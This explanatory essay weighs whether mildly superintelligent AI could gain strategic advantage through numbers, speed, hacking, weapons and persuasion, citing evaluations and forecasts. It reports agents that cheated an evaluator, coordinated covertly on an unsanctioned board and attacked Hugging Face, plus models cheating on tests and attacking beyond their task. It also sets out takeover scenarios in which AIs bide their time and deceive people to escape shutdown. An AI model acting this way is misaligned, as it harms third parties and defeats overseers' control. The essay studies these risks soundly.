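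Sotala points out that an officer authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war, with "no superhuman smarts needed". The officer would not rule anything afterwards, and could not expect to win against an enemy able to retaliate. His advantage comes from his position, not from superior technology or judgement. Sotala also cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce some 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. He thinks such weapons have not yet caused a global catastrophe because of the values of the people in charge of them, not because they are difficult to use.

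### Crucial capabilities

A common objection to the idea of superintelligence is that intelligence is not one quantity. On this view, a system can be brilliant at chemistry and poor at persuasion, so it makes little sense to imagine an AI that is simply "smarter" than people and therefore able to defeat them. Today's systems do have uneven abilities, which gives the objection some support.

Sotala argues that an AI can be dangerous if it is good enough at whatever its plan requires, even if it isn't superhuman at everything. He calls such abilities crucial capabilities, and names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as three likely ones. In the abstract of *Disjunctive scenarios of catastrophic AI risk*, he notes that they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. One crucial capability can also make up for the lack of another. An AI skilled at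 manipulation could recruit people with the expertise it lacks, and one skilled at hacking could steal secrets for blackmail.

Uneven ability does little to prevent an AI from causing a catastrophe that kills ten million people, but it is a real obstacle to ruling the world. Releasing a disease might take one exceptional capability and a few human helpers. Ruling the world involves defeating armies, preventing rebellion and keeping an economy running, and an AI might be bad at any of these.

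In Sotala's account, an AI becomes a catastrophic risk when its offensive ability in some crucial domain is enough to beat existing defences. The same skill at designing pathogens is therefore less dangerous in a world with rapid vaccines and good surveillance for new diseases. Similarly, the EA Forum's entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today.

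No fixed test score can therefore mark when a mildly superintelligent AI becomes dangerous. If defenders use similar AI to repair their software, an ability that would have brought down a power grid one year may achieve little the next. The danger is greatest when an offensive ability arrives before the defence against it, and the length of that gap may matter more than the AI's intelligence.

### What each degree demands of a mild AI

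A mildly superintelligent AI can gain a major strategic advantage only if it has one crucial capability that current defences cannot counter, or controls existing weapons. The largest nuclear powers already have this degree of advantage without AI. Mild superintelligence would make the biggest difference to a group without such weapons, or to an independent AI.

An independent AI that wanted to survive would need a greater advantage. It depends on power stations, spare parts and the people who supply them, so wrecking the economy would destroy the AI too. Sotala argues that an AI can risk attacking at a lower level of ability if it can harm its opponents selectively or rebuild what it destroys. A mild AI that still needs human labour could do little rebuilding, so narrow attacks or extortion would be more attractive than a pandemic. It might still risk a more destructive attack if it expected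 a rival AI to act first.

An AI can give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it produces a new military capability faster than rivals can copy it, and that capability protects the owner from nuclear retaliation. If the owner is a state, the AI would not have to excel at government or persuasion, because the state already has ministries and an army. A company would be worse placed. KatjaGrace remarked that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, any small group involved in making it would have found it hard to do the same.

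A decisive strategic advantage requires being stronger than everyone else combined and having some way to stay ahead. Many people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate the world assume that automated AI research will widen its lead. In what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", AI takes over AI research, the gap between the leader and its rivals grows ever faster, and nobody can catch up. A mildly superintelligent AI that does not improve itself would not widen the lead this way. Its owner would have to hold rivals back by force or treaty, which means finding and shutting down their AI projects, year after year, in countries that would rather continue them. An owned AI could plan such a campaign, but its owner would have to supply inspectors, soldiers and a credible threat. An independent AI would first have to gain control of a government that had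 them.

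## Advantage from numbers and speed

AIs no cleverer than people could overpower them if enough copies ran at once. Copying a model takes no research, so even an AI that never improved itself could gain power this way. Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagined AIs with roughly human abilities, each able to do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He assumed for the sake of argument that they would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asked only whether they could defeat it, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

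### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of material and adjusts it along the way, whereas a finished model processes only what its current task needs. Once training ends, the same hardware can therefore run a great many copies.

Karnofsky based his figures on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing it would take to train and run a transformative AI. He supposed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that one copy would use 10¹⁴ operations per second. If C is the computing used in training, r is the rate at which one copy uses computing, and T is how long the copies run, the number of copies is

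N = C / (r × T).

A year has about 3.156 × 10⁷ seconds, so

N = 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.156 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million.

Karnofsky pointed out that several hundred million copies of an AI would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and more than 100 times the American armed forces, including reserves. They would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These comparisons may understate the workforce, because a copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

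He expected the number of AIs to grow, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. In time, their "virtual economy" might be at least as big as the human one. The research could become a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement, which this scenario excludes, but renting hardware could not.

Karnofsky's training figure is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of the computing available in 2036, and his figure for the computing needed to run each copy is about a tenth of her central estimate. Both choices raise the number of copies, and using her central estimates instead gives about 3 million, a hundredth as many. Karnofsky noted that central assumptions throughout would strengthen his case, because they imply a larger training run, but would also make the date later.

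### How many copies today's hardware might run

Karnofsky's workforce is so large partly because he assumes an enormous training run. At 2021 prices of roughly one dollar per 10¹⁷ operations, that run would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output.

A version closer to the present might start with 10²⁷ operations, a thousandth of his figure. Suppose that the model uses a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns in training) to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose also that each parameter takes two operations per token, and that 50 tokens per second counts as one person's pace. One copy then needs

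2 × 10¹² × 50 = 10¹⁴ operations per second,

the same as Karnofsky's running cost, and the training budget would support about 317,000 copies for a year. Developers seldom publish these quantities, so the inputs are round assumptions and not measurements. A model a tenth the size would allow ten times as many copies, and so would counting five tokens per second as a person's pace.

The number of copies also depends on the length of training. If the developer had finished the training run in three months, the same hardware could run four times as many copies at once, or about 1.3 million.

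Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described something close to this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The "powerful AI" in his essay is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Its developer can use the training hardware to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the number of copies on the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027. He added that slow responses from the physical world or other software might limit the copies' speed. His AI would be near the top of the mild range, since it is superhuman in most fields but still limited by how fast the world responds.

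Amodei also asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that a country of 50 million such geniuses has appeared. He supposed that the country could take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take, and thought it "would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

Running more copies of an AI and running each copy faster use the same supply of computing power. A copy that thinks ten times as fast uses roughly ten times as much, so a developer cannot increase both without more hardware or a more efficient model.

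Companies already run large numbers of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not rate Claude as fully autonomous in any area it measured, so the agents were not equivalent to 30,000 employees.

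| Estimate | Copies at once | Speed relative to a person | Person-years of work in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for about 2036 | 317 million | 1 | 317 million |
| A year's use of a 10²⁷-operation budget | 317,000 | 1 | 317,000 |
| Amodei's definition, with one million copies | 1 million | 10 to 100 | 10 million to 100 million |
| Amodei's imaginary country | 50 million | 10 | 500 million |
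| Anthropic's main internal platform, August 2026 | 30,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic's agents numbered about one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's population. The gap could close quickly if developers build much larger clusters, but they may not use those clusters to run one coordinated workforce, because customers compete for the same chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A developer that used all its hardware for its own projects would lose the revenue from those customers.

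### From headcount to power

Karnofsky concluded that a hostile population of AIs comparable in size to humanity would be "a civilization-level problem". But population is an imperfect measure of power, even among people. A country does not always win a war against a neighbour with a tenth of its population, and an AI population would have additional weaknesses.

The AI copies would first need useful work to do. A car maker that suddenly acquired a million skilled remote workers would have to decide what each should work on, combine their results and keep them from undoing one another's work. Meanwhile, its factories would build cars no faster. If each supervisor could oversee ten copies, 317 million copies would need nine levels of supervision. If each level passed on instructions correctly 99 per cent of the time, about 91 per cent would reach the bottom intact.

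AIs may coordinate in large numbers better than people do. Much scientific work divides into parts that workers can do separately, and more capable AIs could supervise simpler ones. Copies of one model should also be able to predict each other easily. If AI spread through the economy over several years, companies would have time to learn how to organise it, but an attacker who acquired the whole workforce at once would not.

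Similarity also has a drawback, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 101 advisers vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, however many advisers vote.

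Most real cases fall in between. When the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of n copies reduces the variance of the error as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates would. With a correlation of only 0.1, this number never exceeds 10, however many copies take part. The limit applies to judgement and not to labour, so a million copies can still check a million different files. But a plan for world domination depends heavily on a few judgements, such as whether an enemy will retaliate, and on those questions a vast population might be little wiser than a small committee. An opponent who found a way to deceive one copy could also deceive the rest.

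### Work that has to wait

Speed runs into a limit that engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction p of a project s times faster and the rest stays the same, the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

A weapons project might take 100 weeks, with 90 for analysis and design and 10 for tests that faster thinking can't shorten. An AI that works 100 times faster would cut the 90 weeks to 0.9, so the project would take 10.9 weeks and be about 9.2 times as fast. An AI that works 1,000 times faster would raise this only to 9.9 times, and no thinking speed could raise it above 10. With the first AI, cutting the tests from 10 weeks to 5 would help far more, making the project almost 17 times as fast.

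An owner with many laboratories can find a good design sooner by running experiments side by side, but each experiment still takes just as long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives some of Anthropic's examples of things that even a self-improving AI could not speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that most recent discoveries made with AI's help came in areas where people can check results fairly quickly, such as mathematics.

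AI companies offer the best evidence so far of how individual speed translates into overall speed. In November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation at Anthropic that lasted about 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. But since October 2025, scores on the company's index of model ability had been rising only about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

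The twelvefold figure is doubtful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it came from informal polls that METR considered very weak evidence. If the figure were correct and research followed Amdahl's law, a 1.9-fold gain would mean that AI had sped up only about half of the work. METR put the overall acceleration at about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of it to AI. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

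Respondents to an earlier survey, METR (2026), made more modest claims. They estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold gain a year before. METR's own staff, who knew of past gaps between perceived and actual productivity, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Researchers also disagree about how much faster workers would have to become to double the pace of AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed about 5 times. It thought a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implied about 8 times, and it took Anthropic's own estimate to mean about 40 times. Under Amdahl's law, a fivefold speedup for workers doubles the pace if it applies to 63 per cent of the process. A fortyfold speedup needs to apply to only 51 per cent, but at that share even infinitely fast workers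 would only slightly more than double the pace.

Software research is a favourable case for AI because it needs few factories or field trials. A military project would probably gain less from the same workforce unless it relied mainly on software or on weapons that already existed. A twofold or ninefold gain could still matter in a contest between states, but it would matter much less for an independent AI that starts with almost nothing.

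### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers 26 June to 13 July.

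OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR figures cited in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. About 700 took part in the attack.

The agents had a much narrower aim than gaining power. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat and to make an automated evaluator accept the results. They delegated parts of this work to each other, and it came to include the attack on Hugging Face.

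The incident is direct evidence that greater numbers can make AI agents more capable. Without anyone organising them to do so, the agents coordinated to pursue goals that none of them could have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

The agents also showed less self-interest than a human group might. Mother Jones reports that some described themselves as "sacrificing" their own success for the benefit of the "swarm". One wrote "We should obey collective", stalled, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. If this behaviour is common, a large group of AIs might avoid some of the bargaining and desertion that weaken human armies. But sharing a message board did not fully unite the agents, since about 500 of the 1,200 did not take part in the attack.

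Ajeya Cotra, a METR investigator who wrote the report that Karnofsky used in 2022, compared the incident with those of six months earlier and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her judgement deserves attention because she had studied the records, but the agents had not attempted most of what a takeover would require. OpenAI supplied their computers and electricity, and the agents did not have to earn money, recruit people or keep operating while their owner tried to remove them.

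The number of agents also made the hacks hard to investigate. In under three weeks, a little over a thousand agents produced more evidence than the three investigators could check unaided. Reading all of it themselves would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacks. They found it unreliable at this kind of work. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

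### Switching the machines off

A common objection to Karnofsky's argument is that people can switch the machines off. An AI population of any size would seem to remain under its owners' control if it depends on computers that humans run.

Karnofsky agreed that this would make things harder for the AIs, but thought a large population could probably find a way to become safe from shutdown. He expected companies to spread AI throughout the economy, perhaps including many robots and weapons, because doing so is profitable. The AIs could behave well until they had a good chance of success, much as rebels often avoid isolated uprisings that would fail. By then, shutting down every suspect system would deprive people of services they relied on.

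The AIs would also need what Karnofsky called a "headquarters", meaning property where they could operate without interference. They might persuade, deceive or threaten people into providing it, or make a deal with a government. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might not recognise the danger. Later, the AIs might have enough weapons and human allies to deter attack, as many small countries do now. They could also spread across several sites to survive the loss of any one.

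Restricting the number of AIs might not solve the problem. If people used only a tiny fraction of the world's computers for AI, a single system that escaped could take over some of the rest with little competition. Karnofsky quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The computing shortage that Epoch AI reported makes this less likely at present, because customers would probably notice if the capacity they wanted was already in use.

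Much of Karnofsky's case depends on unity among AIs. He considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and could hold each other in check. He answered that this would not help if the AIs shared goals that humans did not, and were willing to cooperate against humans. The outcome would then depend on the strength of all AIs compared with that of all humans. This follows from his assumption, but the assumption is doubtful in a world of rival states. American and Chinese systems might be trained differently and given opposing tasks, and each side would have reason to look for signs that its AI was helping the other. Close copies within one developer's data centres would find it easier to cooperate.

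Rivalry between states could also make shutdown harder. In the years before 2036, governments that saw AI as essential to their survival might take control of its development and turn the available hardware to military work. They might build protected sites with their own power supplies, staffed by people taught to expect foreign sabotage. Such a site would already provide much of what an independent AI needed for a headquarters, and its staff might dismiss a warning about the AI as an enemy trick. The staff could still cut the power if they recognised the danger in time and were willing to leave their country without its AI.

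The argument does not depend on having hundreds of millions of copies if a government provides this protection. A few thousand capable agents inside a military data centre might be more dangerous than a million spread across rented servers, because they would start with guards, electricity and perhaps access to weapons.

Even with a secure headquarters, an AI would still depend on spare parts and the people who supply them. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would have about 59 per cent left after five years and 35 per cent after ten. A stockpile might slow the decline, but replacing chips indefinitely would require mines, factories and transport as well as data centres.

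Robots could reduce the need for people. Amodei suggested that AIs could take control of existing robots and speed up the development of new ones. He also doubted that control requires a physical presence, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met. An independent AI would therefore need the cooperation of enough workers to keep its supply chains running, but not the consent of humanity. It would need to keep most people alive until machines could replace them, but it might still be able to rule them.

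Switching off an AI also requires somebody to notice in time that it has become dangerous. Mint reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic examines every action by the agents on the company's internal platform before the action takes effect. In August 2026, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of them to a person. This may be the only practical way to supervise so many agents, but the decision to switch them off then depends partly on other AIs.

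An off switch does not protect a rival state from an AI that serves its owner, because the owner controls the switch and wants the machines to keep running. A rival that felt threatened would have to persuade the owner to shut the AI down, sabotage it from a distance, or destroy the data centres and the power lines that supply them. If the data centres were underground or in several countries, destroying them might require a war.

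## Advantage from hacking, weapons, persuasion and planning

Running many copies of an AI gives a state power over its rivals only if the copies are good at something the rivals have reason to fear. Four crucial capabilities (single skills that would be dangerous even in an otherwise ordinary AI) are hacking, weapons development, persuasion and strategic planning. Researchers have run experiments on the first three, but planning a war is much harder to test, and the argument about it relies mainly on history and theory. Most of the experiments set an AI against a person or a small organisation, whereas a rival state has specialists, money and probably AI of its own.

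### Hacking

To dominate another state by hacking, an attacker would have to break into many well-defended systems, stay hidden in them and disable them all when it wanted to act. It would then have to keep them disabled long enough for its armed forces to take advantage. An AI that has escaped its makers needs to do much less, because it can look for the weakest targets on the internet and take money or computing power from them.

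The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether an AI can carry out a complete attack. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

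In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample. An AI with a constant 45 per cent chance of success would finish three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in another quarter. The scores on The Last Ones therefore don't prove that the newer version was better, although its success on the second network also suggests that it was.

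Neither network had a security team or defensive software. The AI started with access to each network and was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks.

Defenders could change the result a great deal, because a long attack gives them many chances to notice it. Suppose that an attacker would succeed with probability S if nobody were watching, and that defenders have a chance d of catching it at each of n steps. Its chance of success falls to

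S × (1 − d)ⁿ.

If S is 60 per cent and an attack takes 32 steps, a 5 per cent chance of detection at each step reduces the chance of success to about 12 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance reduces it to about 2 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, because some steps are easier to detect than others and a good attacker would choose the ones that are harder to detect. AISI planned to add active defences to its networks but had not announced any results from defended networks by late October 2026.

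The consultancy Booz Allen tested models against a defended network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, only Claude Mythos reached the end of the test. Booz Allen gave the models no supporting software, so its ranking describes what each could do alone, not what a well-equipped attacker could do with it. The firm scored the models using intrusion-detection sensors, but a security team trying to expel them would be a harder test.

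AISI also estimates how fast hacking ability is growing. For a set of smaller tasks, it measures a time horizon like METR's, but for an 80 per cent chance of success instead of 50. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend.

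These estimates are least certain for the best models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't measure how long a task the model could manage. AISI also limits the computing that models can use on these tasks, so the results understate what a rich attacker could achieve. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the two simulated networks, reports that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, with no sign of a plateau. If each tenfold increase in spending brings a similar gain, a state can buy results that a criminal gang can't afford. But AISI found some cheating by models in all its hacking tests, so scores may partly reflect shortcuts that a real target would not have.

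### The "Critical" rating

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability on the company's scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

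A model that fully met this definition would be useful in a conflict between states, but OpenAI's published evidence is narrower. In expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It is a matter of judgement whether success against a few programs shows an ability to attack "many" critical systems.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, also found a large improvement. Its main test uses real software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

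| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's difficulty predictions were imprecise. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

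OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", because OpenAI reported an attack that got past the browser's protections, whereas in one of Irregular's successful browser attacks an important protection was switched off. Irregular's results on evasion may matter more for a contest between states, because a state preparing to disable an enemy's networks would have to stay hidden in them for months. Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts at tasks that involved avoiding detection, and Sol in 51 per cent, so on this evidence the newer model was no better at hiding.

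The AI would also need to attack only the targets its owner chose. OpenAI built tests that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. But AISI reported later in September that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI has also disclosed an incident in which agents in a routine test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In a crisis, an AI that took unauthorised action could attack a third country that its owner wanted to keep out of the conflict.

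Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thought hacking was the field where a superior AI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, still doubted that an AI's hacking could leave an enemy defenceless. Russia had every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but did not bring Ukrainian society to a halt. States also keep some critical systems physically disconnected from other networks, and he saw no reliable way for an AI to reach them.

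The Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected an Iranian enrichment plant's computers, which were not connected to the internet, and damaged about a thousand centrifuges. But it took years to prepare, probably needed a person to carry it inside, and delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. An AI might prepare such an attack faster, but it would still need someone to bring the worm into the plant.

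### Whether hacking tools favour the defender

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before an attacker does. In July 2026, AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used several frontier models to search a test version of their research platform for vulnerabilities. They found and fixed several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

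Whether equal access favours the attacker or the defender depends on how good the tools are. Suppose that a program has F flaws, attackers find a share a of them, and defenders independently find and repair a share d. The number left for attackers to use is

F × a × (1 − d).

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If each side finds 10 per cent, attackers can use the 9 they found that defenders missed. If each finds 50 per cent, attackers can use 25, and if each finds 90 per cent, they can again use 9. Equal progress can therefore make a program less safe at first and safer later. An attacker who needs only one flaw may still find it among the remaining nine, and slow repairs help attackers at every stage.

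Developers can help defenders by restricting who gets a model first. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and then to a programme for defenders. In July, AISI estimated that recent models that anyone can download were about as good at hacking as restricted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. This gap suggests how long defenders have before many more attackers can use similar tools, but AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether downloadable models would match the latest jumps in hacking ability.

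The head start helps only defenders the developer trusts. A rival state without access could not search its own systems with the best tools, while the developer's government might be able to use those tools to find ways into them. Besides finding flaws, defenders have to notice and remove intruders who are already inside, and current models may be weak at this. SecurityBrief reports that they fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders in a benchmark from Simbian, though Simbian sells security products and has an interest in the result.

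The measured ability is therefore much closer to what an independent AI needs than to what one state needs to dominate another. An escaped AI would only need to attack poorly defended businesses to get started.

### Weapons

Much of the discussion of AI and biological weapons is about AI helping amateurs. States already employ expert biologists, and several ran large weapons programmes in the twentieth century, so AI that turned beginners into competent technicians would add little to their power. AI would change the balance between states if it helped experts invent a weapon that rivals could not counter, or produce weapons much faster than rivals.

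The largest published trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), measured how much AI helps beginners. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type not known to cause disease. All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off.

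Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent would do so with AI and 12 per cent without it. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the hardest tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Nine successes are too few to rule out a useful effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also split the tasks into 22 stages and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the stage. AI seems to have helped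 beginners start the tasks and get further, but not to have helped many finish.

The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or connect the separate tasks into one process, which are important parts of a real project. The models tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst case for newer ones.

For a state, the bigger omission is that the trial included no experts. Hong and colleagues suggested that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas trained researchers can discard bad suggestions and use good ones. An expert team could therefore gain much more from the same model, but it could also gain little because it already knew most of what the model could tell it. The trial is more relevant to an independent AI, which would need human helpers if it had no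 laboratory of its own. If it could recruit only beginners, the trial suggests that most of them would have failed with the models of 2025.

Military research is mostly secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much AI is speeding it up. History suggests that design is often a small part of developing a weapon. The Manhattan Project spent about 4 per cent of its money at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. More than 80 per cent went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, whose plants produced the uranium and plutonium that even a superhuman designer would have needed.

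Production matters even more once a war starts. In Weisiger's account, an AI-equipped army would need a constant supply of new equipment, because any system that gave it a large advantage would become the enemy's main target. If a state makes P machines a month and loses a fraction L of its stock each month, the stock settles at

P / L.

A state that makes 1,000 drones a month and loses half its stock monthly can keep about 2,000. An AI could double that stock without a new factory by designing drones that are lost at half the rate. But if the enemy then attacks the new drones more intensively and the monthly loss rate returns to a half, the stock will fall back to about 2,000.

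AI can probably help soonest with the software of existing weapons, such as missile guidance or drone coordination. This favours whoever has the largest arsenal and gives little advantage to a company or an independent AI that has no weapons.

Defenders can also use AI to design countermeasures. Weisiger notes that both sides in Ukraine have countered drones with jamming and even simple netting. He expects well-supplied defensive positions to become harder to attack as defenders adopt advanced AI. A new weapon could still succeed before the enemy had a countermeasure, so its value would depend on how soon its owner could build enough of it to matter.

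With disease, the defender has more physical work to do. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Designing the vaccine faster would have saved at most a few days of those 11 months. AI could help more by planning trials and production, and by detecting outbreaks early.

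A contagious disease would be a poor weapon for conquest because the state that released it would have to protect its own people from it. The state would probably need to vaccinate them in advance, and the preparations might alert its rivals.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for downloadable protein models, but might stop working if someone trained them further. A state with expert biologists and its own computers would be well placed to do that extra training.

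### Persuasion

A persuasive AI would give one state an advantage over another if it could change what the other government did, by convincing that country's leaders, soldiers or enough of its voters. Experiments have measured whether AI can change individuals' opinions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The table shows how far the persuaders moved opinion compared with a non-political chat.

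| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people. Forty-three of the debaters trained for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

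The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more in the same time. It averaged 294 words per message and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from an average of about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

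Ministers usually discuss a major decision in meetings, where people speak at human speed, and their advisers can check the facts overnight. They rarely decide after one person has exchanged messages with a stranger for fifteen minutes. These conditions would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The researchers also note that their results might not hold for persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and leaders already know and trust most of their advisers.

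The effects also faded. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Repeated conversations might sustain the change, but the experiments did not test that.

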